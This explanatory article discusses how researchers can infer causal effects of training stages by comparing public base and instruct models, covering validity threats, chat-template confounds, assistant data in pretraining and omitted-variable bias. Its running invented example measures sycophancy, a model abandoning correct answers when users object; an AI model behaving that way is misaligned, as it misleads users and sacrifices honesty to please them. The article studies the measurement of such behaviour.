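# Inferring the causal effects of training recipes from public model families

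## What does it mean to say that a training recipe caused a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in stages. Its *training recipe* is everything they control in the process, including the architecture, the data, the order of the stages, the settings and the random seeds. Many developers let anyone download their models, usually as part of a *model family*, a group of models that share a name and central parts of their recipe.

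To find out what training does, researchers often compare a public *base model*, which has mainly learned to continue text, with the *instruct model* that the same developer made from it by further training on how to behave as an assistant. Suppose the instruct model gives in more readily when a user insists on something false. Certain conditions must hold for the comparison to support the conclusion that the further training caused this difference, and many papers never discuss them.

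### How developers make a language model

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the training stages because its developers published nearly everything about it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence and gives amounts.

In *pretraining*, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. *Mid-training* follows, on 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering. Olmo's developers included instructions and written-out reasoning in this stage to prepare the model for later training. A last stretch of 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, trains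 it to handle long documents and completes the base model.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, often in three steps. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model answers problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

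The Olmo team made three kinds of model from its base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The team trained both with SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data. It made Olmo 3 RL-Zero by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

Few developers publish this much. A *fully open* model comes with its data, its code and often checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An *open-weight* model comes with weights and usually a technical report. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked what developers had disclosed about the pretraining of 41 releases, 27 of them open-weight. They found a description of the training stages for every release and the size of the dataset for 37. Only three releases met their standard for describing the mix of subject domains in the data, and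 only two met it for the mix of languages.

For post-training, checkpoints from each stage are the most useful thing an outsider can get. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes the way models use what they represent. It follows this change stage by stage for three base models, two from the OLMo line and one from Apertus, because their developers had released those checkpoints. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, it compares only the base model and the finished instruct model. For some models, even the base version is unreleased, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model.

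Commercial chatbots reveal even less, because users see only the text that the whole product outputs. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that hidden prompts, filters and attached tools all shape this text. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably attribute a behaviour to the language model inside the product, let alone to one part of its training.

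### Why researchers study models they did not train

The obvious way to learn what a stage of training does is to train one model with it and another without it, but almost nobody can afford to do this at the scale of current models. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips (H100 GPUs). Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers in April 2024 about their computing resources. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Even if those four were H100s running at the same speed per chip, the Olmo run would take them about 39 years. Academic hardware has improved since then, but not enough to close that gap. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*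 (2026) analysed papers from leading language-processing conferences and found that only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from a university.

Companies face a version of the same limit. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, observe that the largest models are so expensive that a developer can train each of them only once. A copy of such a model trained without one particular stage will usually not exist. Developers do still experiment a great deal. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Roughly a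 tenth of that went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest on things like trial experiments and synthetic data.

Without controlled experiments, researchers can misjudge what caused a model's gains. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its large gains to its contrastive loss, a training objective that rewards the model for matching each image with its own caption. It took three years for more controlled experiments to show that researchers had given the loss too much credit.

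### The effect of a change to a recipe

König and colleagues treat all of this as a problem of causal inference. They use the *potential outcomes* framework from statistics, in which every unit of study has one outcome it would show with a treatment and another it would show without. Their definition of a treatment effect is:

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ (psi) is the training recipe under study. The *treatment*, a, is a specific change to that recipe, and the outcome, y, is any measurable property of the finished model. y(a) is the outcome with the change, and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is the expected value, which is the average over the remaining random variation between runs. The bar followed by ψ means "given this recipe". The difference between the two averages is τ (tau), the *treatment effect*.

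The ψ means that the effect is specific to one recipe. For example, adding mathematics data might raise reasoning scores a good deal in a recipe that had little of it, but not at all in one that already had plenty.

In an invented example, let ψ be a recipe that starts from a fixed base model and ends with SFT on a fixed set of conversations, with fixed settings. Let a be the addition of DPO on a particular set of 200,000 preference pairs. Let y measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the percentage of factual questions on which the model abandons a right answer after the user wrongly objects to it.

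In the ideal experiment, investigators train many models with the change and many without it, hold everything else fixed and compare the averages. Say they do ten runs of each kind. The models without DPO give way on 22% of the questions on average, and the models with it on 31%. The estimated effect is 9 percentage points. (König and colleagues count random seeds as part of the recipe, so a strict reader would hold those fixed too. In practice the investigators would want fresh seeds for each run, because hardly anyone cares what DPO does under one particular seed.)

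The models with DPO also had more training in total. If the investigators want to know what preference optimisation does beyond what extra training of any kind would do, they need a different control group, which gets the same number of additional steps of SFT. Both experiments are sound, but they estimate different effects.

Because DPO comes late in training, all twenty runs can start from the same base model, which saves most of the compute. The result is then shown only for that base model, and DPO might have a different effect on a model from another pretraining run.

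*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) comes close to this design at small scale, using the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The study reran mid-training from the end-of-pretraining checkpoint with some of the data replaced, then put the treated model and a control through SFT, DPO and RLVR with the same settings. This was possible because the Allen Institute had published that checkpoint, its optimiser state and the configuration for the next stage. The final weights alone would not have been enough.

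### Where an approximation can go wrong

When researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, they approximate it. König and colleagues group the ways an approximation can fail by which of four kinds of validity is threatened, a scheme they adapt from the social sciences.

*Statistical validity* is about noise. In the invented case, suppose that single runs range from 18% to 26% without DPO and from 27% to 35% with it. Someone who compared one run of each recipe could find a gap of anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points.

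An estimate can be precise without measuring a causal effect. *Internal validity* requires that the difference between the models comes from the change under study. If recent models with a new architecture score higher on some benchmark, the architecture may be the cause, but so may the training data, since both can change with release date.

*External validity* is the extent to which a real effect in one recipe also holds in others. DPO could add 9 points of sycophancy to a one-billion-parameter model and none to a model thirty times larger. The average effect over many families may also differ from the effect in any one of them.

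*Construct validity* concerns whether the treatment and outcome in a study match those in the research question. To learn how much private text a model memorises during pretraining, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on such text over several passes. In pretraining, though, a model may train on a document only once, and it typically forgets documents from early in training. König and colleagues conclude that these fine-tuning experiments overstate the privacy risk. A comparison of public models has the same problem if the question is about DPO but the only instruct model available also went through SFT and RLVR.

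König and colleagues write these requirements as a chain, and a break in any link invalidates the conclusion. The estimate β̂ must be close to β, the true value of the quantity in the data, and β must equal the causal effect τ. The effect must be the same in the recipe under study and the target recipe, and it must still hold when any substitutes for the treatment and outcome are replaced with the real ones.

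They also group the approximations into three strategies, which tend to break in different places.

| Strategy | What researchers do | Main threats to validity |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Run a controlled experiment on a smaller model, or with a cheaper treatment or outcome | External, for smaller models; construct, for substitute treatments and outcomes |
| Observational | Compare existing models and train no new ones | Internal above all; statistical and external as well |
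| Single-run | Treat parts of one training run, such as individual documents, as separate cases | Internal, because every document changes the same weights; often external too |

Comparisons of public model families are *observational studies*. Their advantage is that the evidence comes from full-size models that someone else paid to train. König and colleagues argue that whenever researchers save compute in this way, they have to rely on assumptions, some of which can't be tested.

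Some approximations still hold up well. König and colleagues themselves cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from experiments with a thousandth of the compute. DeepSeek could check its prediction by training the large model, but a researcher who compares public models usually can't run such a check and so has to rely more on the assumptions.

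### When an association counts as an effect

An observational study begins with an association, meaning that models with some feature behave differently, on average, from models without it. Treating the raw difference as the feature's effect assumes four conditions, whether or not the paper mentions them.

*Exchangeability* means that the treated models, had they not been treated, would have turned out on average like the untreated models. In symbols, this is Y(a) ⊥ A, which means that the outcome a model would show under treatment a is statistically independent of A, the treatment it actually had. Random assignment secures this in an experiment. Without it, people may choose the treatment for reasons that also affect the outcome. In the heart transplant example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), 69% of the patients who received a heart were in critical condition, against 43% of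 those who did not. Simply comparing death rates would mix the effect of the transplant with the effect of being sicker.

Developers are in the position of the doctors. A company that can afford a large preference dataset for DPO may also have cleaner pretraining data and more staff to test for sycophancy before release. Each of these is a *confounder*, a common cause of the training choice and the outcome.

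Selective publication can also break exchangeability. König and colleagues point to evidence that some developers privately test many variants on a benchmark and publish only the best score. The published results will therefore make those developers' training recipes look more effective than they were.

Researchers can weaken the exchangeability condition by comparing models that are alike in everything they can measure, such as size and amount of data. Exchangeability then has to hold only within each group of similar models. Researchers still cannot verify it, because they would need to know how the treated models would have behaved without the treatment, and those untreated versions do not exist. However many variables researchers record, according to *Causal Inference*, "there is no way to test that the assumption is correct".

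*Positivity* is easier to check. It requires each treatment under comparison to occur in the sample, that is, P(A = a) > 0. Among the three base models that *Represented but misread* follows through their training stages, only Olmo 3 has a version with reinforcement learning and no SFT, so a study restricted to the other two could not estimate the effect of leaving SFT out. Matching models more strictly to achieve exchangeability tends to make positivity harder to meet, because in groups matched finely enough by size, data and date, either every model had DPO or none did.

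*No interference* means that a model's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on the treatments other models received. This is almost always true of separate runs in a controlled experiment. It can fail for public models because developers sometimes train on the outputs of other companies' models, a practice known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. If a company trains on Claude's answers, a change in Claude's post-training can alter how sycophantic that company's model is, even if the company keeps the rest of its recipe the same.

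The last condition is *consistency*, which means that if a model had treatment a, the outcome researchers observe is the y(a) of the definition. This holds only if the treatment's name refers to a single treatment. Otherwise researchers are "comparing different treatments under the same label", as the medical methods paper *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* puts it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding. Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some supplement it while others do not, so "starting breastfeeding" may have no single effect on a baby's weight at three months.

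### "Post-training" names many treatments

"The effect of post-training", like "the effect of starting breastfeeding", does not specify a single treatment. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 released checkpoints from seven lineages, with one base, one SFT and one "Aligned" model in each. The "Aligned" models were trained with DPO in four lineages, with reinforcement learning from feedback based on human preferences in two, and with a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO in the seventh, DeepSeekMath. The study lists the objective for every lineage, but an average over all seven still combines the effects of several treatments, in proportions that depend on which models happened to be available.

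The order of the stages also varies. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Even "the effect of DPO" is therefore ambiguous, because DPO was applied directly after SFT in OLMo 2 but to a model that reinforcement learning had already changed in Apertus.

Holding the base model fixed does not remove the problem. Think, Instruct and RL-Zero are all post-trained from the same Olmo 3 7B base, but subtracting the base model's sycophancy score from each of theirs may give three different values for the effect of post-training.

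It can also be unclear which model is the untreated one. *Coopshift* notes that the SFT version of InternLM2 came from InternLM2-Base, and that the developer separately released InternLM2-7B, which had additional pretraining. A researcher who took InternLM2-7B as the starting point would count a difference in pretraining as part of the effect of SFT.

The description of a recipe should name the details that could plausibly change the outcome being studied. A recipe has too many details to list them all, and most of them probably do not matter for a given outcome. For sycophancy, it matters a great deal whether the people or programs that ranked the DPO pairs favoured responses that agreed with the user, but the brand of GPU very likely does not matter.

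By that standard, "Does post-training cause sycophancy?" is too vague to answer by comparing models. A question that could be answered is "Starting from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, how much does DPO on the developers' preference data change the share of right answers that the model gives up when a user objects?"

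## What does the difference between a base model and its instruct version measure?

Researchers who study post-training with public models usually test a base model and its instruct version, then subtract the base model's score from the instruct model's. This is much better than comparing unrelated models, because the two models share everything that happened before post-training. But the difference often includes more than the effect of post-training, and it can even have the wrong sign.

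### What the subtraction removes

Let g_j be the score of the base model in family j. It reflects the architecture, the size, the pretraining data and everything else the developer did up to that point. Post-training changes the score by t_j, so the instruct model scores g_j + t_j. The difference is:

(g_j + t_j) − g_j = t_j

The base score cancels in the subtraction, so researchers don't need to know what produced it. If they instead subtracted the base score of family 2 from the instruct score of family 1, they would get t_1 + (g_1 − g_2). Better pretraining data in family 1 would then look like an effect of post-training.

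In potential-outcomes terms, the base model is the untreated version that most observational studies lack. One pair can therefore give a fair estimate of how one developer's post-training changed one base model, apart from run-to-run variation. This assumes that post-training started from the released base checkpoint, which is easy to get wrong for a family like InternLM2.

Subtracting the base model's score from the instruct model's score removes only effects that add the same amount to both. If pretraining affects how much a model gains from post-training, that influence stays in t_j. For example, a base model that scores 95% on a test can gain at most 5 points.

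The difference also combines the effects of all the post-training stages. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes two passes over more than a million SFT examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores responses for qualities such as truthfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. The SFT data included worked mathematics, code in nearly 40 programming languages and 70,000 logic questions. If Qwen2.5 Instruct reasons better than its base, the cause may be this new data, the reinforcement learning, or both.

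### How an effect of format can look like an effect of training

Instruct models normally receive their prompts in a *chat template*, which adds special markers to show where each turn begins and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Base models normally get plain text, such as a question followed by the word "Answer". When researchers test each model in its usual format, they change both the weights and the prompt.

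In a hypothetical example, researchers test the base and instruct models in both formats and record how often each model abandons a correct answer after the user objects.

| | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 34% |
| Instruct model | 22% | 36% |

The usual comparison, between the base model with a plain prompt and the instruct model with the template, gives a difference of 36 − 20 = 16 points. Post-training adds only 2 points in either format, and the template adds 14 points to either model. Reporting only the usual comparison would therefore attribute all 16 points to post-training.

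In symbols, let Y(w, f) be the score with weights w (B for base, I for instruct) and format f (P for plain, C for chat). Then:

Y(I, C) − Y(B, P) = [Y(I, P) − Y(B, P)] + [Y(I, C) − Y(I, P)]

The first bracket is the effect of training in plain format, which is 2 in the example. The second is the effect of the template on the instruct model, which is 14.

Now suppose the base model had scored 22% with the template instead of 34%, and the other three scores stayed the same. Training would still add 2 points with a plain prompt, but it would add 14 with the template. The 12-point difference between those effects is an *interaction*, because it appears only when the post-trained weights and the template are used together. It should not be attributed to format alone, since the model may have learned in post-training how to behave after the template's markers. The usual comparison gives 16 points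 in both versions of the example, so it cannot distinguish between them.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured three of the four combinations for eight pairs of models with up to 9 billion parameters. Maczan prompted the models to talk about themselves, and a separate language model judged whether each response contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim to experience ("I feel").

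| | Base, plain | Instruct, plain | Instruct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim to experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Post-training cut claims to experience from 5.5% to 1% in the usual comparison, where only the instruct models get the template, but raised them from 5.5% to 15% when all models were run in plain format. Disclaimers changed in the same direction in both comparisons, but 17 points of the 41-point change appear only when the template is added. Maczan did not run the base models with the template, so it is unclear whether the template suppresses claims to experience in any model or only in post-trained ones. The study used only ten prompts about the self, so the exact percentages matter less than the reversal, which comes from a template effect that had the same direction in all eight instruct models.

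Some differences between a base model and its instruct version remain when both get the same prompt format. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs predict human behaviour, giving each model both plain text and the chat template. The data were 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as bargaining over money. For each pair and type of game, the researchers checked which model's predictions correlated better with the human choices. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the instruct model in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template.

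Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage lies in the weights and not in the prompt format. They are right about its direction. But the ratio roughly halved once the formats matched, which suggests that the usual comparison had exaggerated the advantage. (A ratio of wins is only a rough measure of size. The researchers also dropped pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the words for the possible decisions, so the pairs that remained may have differed between formats.)

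The template's effect varies by family and by task, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports a small effect on the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 and a large one on those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the template lowered mathematics accuracy on all six models tested, although the content of the prompts stayed the same.

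Using plain prompts for every model also has a drawback, because instruct models weren't trained for that format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave 41 open-weight models the same prompts, noted that this might disadvantage the instruct models, and retested 21 of them in their own templates. Using the chat template for every model can be impossible. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The paper therefore used the usual comparison and acknowledged that it mixes the effects of post-training with those of template handling.

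### A questionnaire for 206 models

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) faced this obstacle on a much larger scale. They gave a 48-item questionnaire about inner life to 206 open-weight models, including 67 base/post-trained pairs from 11 organisations. The questionnaire has two scales, each running from 0 to 1. One covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, and the other covers distress, loss of control and ambitions that an assistant is not supposed to have.

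In a pilot on one base model, about 5% of answers were usable with the chat template and about 50% with plain completion. The researchers then tried *constrained decoding*, which lets the model output only the numbers on the response scale, and all the answers were usable. They used this method for the base models but tested nearly all the post-trained models through chat templates or a hosted chat service.

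The warmth score was higher after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs, by 0.20 on average. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, but it rose sharply for some companies' models and fell sharply for others'. Plisiecki and colleagues state that these figures combine the effects of post-training and the change in format. But they also conclude that post-training produces the models' warm self-descriptions, a stronger claim than the comparison supports.

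It is hard to guess how much of the 0.20 comes from the format. Maczan's results suggest that a chat template makes models claim fewer feelings, so the true effect of post-training on warmth could be larger than 0.20. But Maczan studied free text, and a base model restricted to outputting a number could be choosing partly by how common each number is in text. Base models struggle with chat templates, but instruct models can complete plain text, so the researchers could have reduced this uncertainty by also testing the post-trained models with plain prompts and constrained decoding.

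Constrained decoding also prevented base models from refusing questions. Post-trained models could refuse, and 23 of the 206 models gave too few valid answers to receive a score. Most of those 23 were post-trained models that refused often. The researchers therefore do not compare refusals between base and post-trained models.

Their finding about size is less vulnerable to format effects. Larger post-trained models scored lower on the distress scale (a correlation of −0.42), while among base models size and score were only weakly correlated (+0.11). Each correlation was computed within one group, so a format effect that was the same for every model could not have produced the difference between them, though one that grew with model size could have. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they ask for a test on new models.

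### Output that may not be an answer

A base model may respond fluently to a question without answering it. It is trained to produce likely continuations of text, and these can include wrong answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that textbooks sometimes print a question, a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A base model that follows this pattern might write "C" and then explain why C is wrong. Scoring software typically reads only the letter and records an error in reasoning.

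When a base model gets something wrong, researchers often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or was not producing an answer at all. Chan and colleagues call this the *instruction-following confound*. They argue that many published claims about language models' reasoning errors and human-like biases are unreliable because the studies used base models.

They illustrate the point with two forms of argument. Both start with the premise that if Ann had lunch then Sam made dinner. The first adds that Ann had lunch, and the second adds that Sam made dinner. A model could complete both by picking the name that has not yet been repeated and copying the words that followed it earlier. This gives a valid conclusion in the first form (Sam made dinner) and an invalid one in the second (Ann had lunch). They ran 7,600 prompts of each form through 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and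 most of the models completed most prompts of both forms this way.

This is good evidence that the models' conclusions did not depend on validity. But the experiment included no instruct models, so it does not show that post-training makes conclusions depend on validity. Chan and colleagues also describe a base model's correct conclusions as by-products of plausible text, which seems too dismissive. A base model that solves most of a large set of unfamiliar arithmetic problems must have some way of working them out, whatever its training rewarded, though its failures are much harder to interpret.

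The difference in score between a base model and its instruct version can mix a change in ability with a change in how often the model attempts the task. Suppose a base model attempts 60% of the problems and gets 70% of those right, so it scores 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. After post-training, it attempts 98% and still gets 70% of those right, so its score rises by about 27 points, to about 69%, with no change in ability.

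Better prompts can reduce this problem. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, found that base models misunderstand instructions and often continue past their answer into a new question. They gave the models a few solved examples, cut off the output when a new problem began, and replaced lettered options with a fill-in-the-blank format. The ranking of base models then agreed better with that of their instruct versions. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models for *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* and found that the base Llama 2 13B performed close to chance without examples. With examples, its results across tasks correlated with those of its instruction-tuned versions.

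The size of the difference therefore depends on how hard the researchers try to get answers out of the base model. Solved examples only partly solve this problem. Chan and colleagues note that a model may copy the examples' format, or match how often each answer occurs in them, without doing the task.

### When the base model looks better at mathematics

Researchers can also overcorrect. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight pairs with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. They used *pass@20*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts is right. The tests included GSM8K (school mathematics), Math-500 (harder problems) and MedCalc (clinical calculations). These are some of the results, in percent:

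| Model and test | Base | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K, no examples | 90.8 | 58.2 | −32.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K, eight examples | 95.4 | 91.5 | −3.9 |
| Kimi K2, GSM8K, no examples | 98.9 | 67.6 | −31.2 |
| Kimi K2, MedCalc, no examples | 76.2 | 70.1 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, MedCalc, no examples | 63.0 | 65.8 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3 3B, Math-500 | 29.0 | 67.2 | +38.2 |
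| Kimi K2, Math-500 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 |

Munjal and colleagues generated attempts differently for base and instruct models, so their GSM8K results without examples don't isolate the effect of post-training. If they did, they would mean that post-training destroyed about a third of these large models' ability at school mathematics. For the base models, they used a method that starts each of the 20 attempts from a different likely first token, so the attempts take different routes. They sampled the instruct models at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at such a low setting repeated attempts come out nearly identical.

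Pass@20 depends heavily on how much a model's attempts vary. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If all 20 attempts are identical, the chance is still 20%.

Base and instruct models also answered in different formats. Base models wrote freely, and a small additional model picked out the answer, while instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the gap for Llama 3 70B fell from 33 points to 4, so most of the original gap probably had little to do with lost ability. Grading software also mattered. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B led its instruct version by 10.8 points under one grader and 0.8 under another.

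The MedCalc base scores for SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B are identical in six of the seven categories, which looks like a copying error, so those results need extra caution. Munjal and colleagues also report that Kimi K2's instruct version scored 94.2% on Math-500 but 76.3% on problems altered so that memorised solutions would fail. They give no base scores for the altered problems, so the base model's score may have dropped just as much.

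Munjal and colleagues say they make no causal claims about instruction tuning, and they leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work, so any loss in performance from post-training remains unmeasured. Their results do show that a base model with a good sampling method can be much stronger than its reputation suggests.

### Base models that have already seen assistant data

Many current base models have learned from more than ordinary human text, despite what the name suggests. The Qwen2.5 base model, for example, learned partly from text that earlier instruct models had selected or written. The Qwen Team used its Qwen2 instruct models to score and filter the pretraining data and to balance the subjects in it. It also had two of them, each with 72 billion parameters, write synthetic pretraining data, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

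Some developers add post-training data directly during mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues list 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT dataset of Tülu 3, an earlier set of assistant models, and 5 billion tokens of Flan instructions in Olmo 3's mid-training mix. Together these make up about 6% of the mix, and written-out reasoning from other models makes up at least as large a share. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction data as a common ingredient of this stage and cites evidence that a share of only 1% greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later.

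Assistant text can also enter a base model's training data by accident, because the web now contains so much of it. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean but does not assume the same of the Llama and Mistral base models.

A base model may already have some of an assistant's behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. The paired difference in refusals of harmful requests is 42 percentage points, and assuming that base models never refuse would overstate it as 90.

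Assistant data does not seem to fully explain the 48%, because one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the requests even though its web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones of its chat version, and some amounted to saying that it did not understand. A commenter on the study reported a test of Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt began by describing a polite and helpful assistant.

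Ordinary human text may therefore be enough to teach a model that assistants turn down some requests. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers related evidence. It found a direction in the internal activity of two instruct models that corresponds to acting as an assistant. Pushing the matching base models along that direction made them start describing themselves as helpful kinds of people. The paper infers that post-training builds the assistant largely out of human characters that the base model already represents.

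The 48% figure is also rough. Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", which probably misses some refusals by base models, whose wording varies more. Missing them would make the gap between base and chat models look too large, while counting confused replies as refusals would make it look too small.

### Which way assistant data biases the difference

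Assistant data in a released base model's training set does not bias an estimate of what one post-training recipe did to that model, because post-training started with that data already in the base. It does cause bias if researchers treat the difference between the base and instruct versions as the effect of all assistant training on a model that had none before.

Let c be the score of an imaginary clean base model, b the score of the released base, and i the score of the instruct model. Then:

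i − c = (i − b) + (b − c)

Researchers observe only i − b, the instruct model's score minus the base model's. If assistant data in the base model's training moved the behaviour in the same direction as post-training did, this difference understates the full effect. Suppose a base model trained without assistant data would refuse 10% of harmful requests, while the released base model refuses 48% and the instruct model refuses 90%. The observed difference is 42 points, but the full effect is 80.

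If the two influences have opposite effects, the observed difference can be too large or have the wrong sign. For example, synthetic assistant text in pretraining might lengthen a model's answers by 50 words, and a reward for conciseness might later shorten them by 20. Comparing the base and instruct versions would then make assistant training appear to shorten answers, although overall it lengthened them by 30 words.

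People outside the company often can't work out the direction. The developer may not have disclosed how much assistant text went into the base model, and even when the amount is public, its effect on a particular behaviour may not be. The refusals of LLaMA 1 are a reason not to assume that all assistant-like behaviour in a base model comes from assistant data.

Tu and colleagues report that instruction data in mid-training also makes later reinforcement learning more effective, so the same post-training might have achieved less on a base model trained without such data. If so, the difference between the base model and its instruct version would understate the total effect of assistant data and overstate what post-training alone would do to a model that had never seen any.

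## How do data, compute and release date distort comparisons between families?

Comparing a base model with its instruct version can't show what the architecture or the pretraining data contributed, because the two models share both. To study these, researchers usually have to compare different families, whose recipes differ in many ways at once.

### Release date as a common cause

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new type of attention layer (the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens) improves mathematics scores. They find that public models with the new layer score higher.

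A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to each thing it directly affects. Here, one arrow runs from the layer to the score, and the researchers want to know its strength. Other arrows run from release date to architecture, data, compute and post-training, each of which also has its own arrow to the score. A developer who starts work in 2025 instead of 2023 can choose newer layers, filter the data better, buy more chips and copy newer post-training methods.

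The layer is therefore connected to the score both by the direct arrow and by a path that runs backwards from the layer to release date, then forwards through the data to the score. This *back-door path* makes the layer and the score correlate even if the layer has no effect.

Researchers could block the path by comparing only models released at about the same time. But if every developer adopted the layer within a few months, none of those models will lack it, and positivity fails. Researchers could instead hold the data, compute and post-training fixed, but developers often don't disclose enough for that. Adjusting for data could also remove part of the layer's effect, because the layer may make training cheaper and lead developers to spend the savings on more data.

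König and colleagues report that newer families need much less compute than older ones to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures may not be the reason, because over the same period developers increasingly adapted their training data to the kinds of tasks in benchmarks.

### The size of the bias

When researchers leave a relevant factor out of a comparison, the resulting error is called *omitted-variable bias*. Let A be 1 for models with the new layer and 0 for the others. Let U be the omitted factor, here the percentage of the pretraining data that consists of instructions and worked answers. Suppose the score Y follows

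Y = α + τA + γU + noise

where τ is the effect of the layer and γ is the effect of one more percentage point of instruction data. Let δ be the difference in average U between models with the layer and models without it. The raw difference in average score is then

τ + γδ

so the bias is γδ, the effect of the omitted factor times its association with the treatment. Here are four invented models for which α = 40, τ = 2 and γ = 3, with no noise:

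| Model | New layer | Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0% | 40 |
| 2 | No | 2% | 46 |
| 3 | Yes | 4% | 54 |
| 4 | Yes | 6% | 60 |

Models with the layer average 57 and those without it average 43, a difference of 14 points. The layer accounts for only 2 of those points. The other 12 come from instruction data, because models with the layer have on average 4 percentage points more of it and each percentage point adds 3 points (3 × 4 = 12).

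The bias can also be negative. Suppose developers used the new layer mostly in models trained with about a third of the compute of the others. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a threefold reduction subtracts about 5. With instruction data equal in both groups, the observed difference would be 2 − 5 = −3, so the layer would appear to lower scores even though it raises them by 2 points.

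If both factors are unbalanced, the observed difference is 2 + 12 − 5 = 9, where 2 is the true effect, 12 is the bias from instruction data and −5 is the bias from compute. Researchers are most likely to have figures for compute. If they adjust only for that, and compute and instruction data are otherwise unrelated, the −5 is removed and the estimate rises to 14, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted 9. Adjusting for one confounder is therefore only sure to help if the others are dealt with too.

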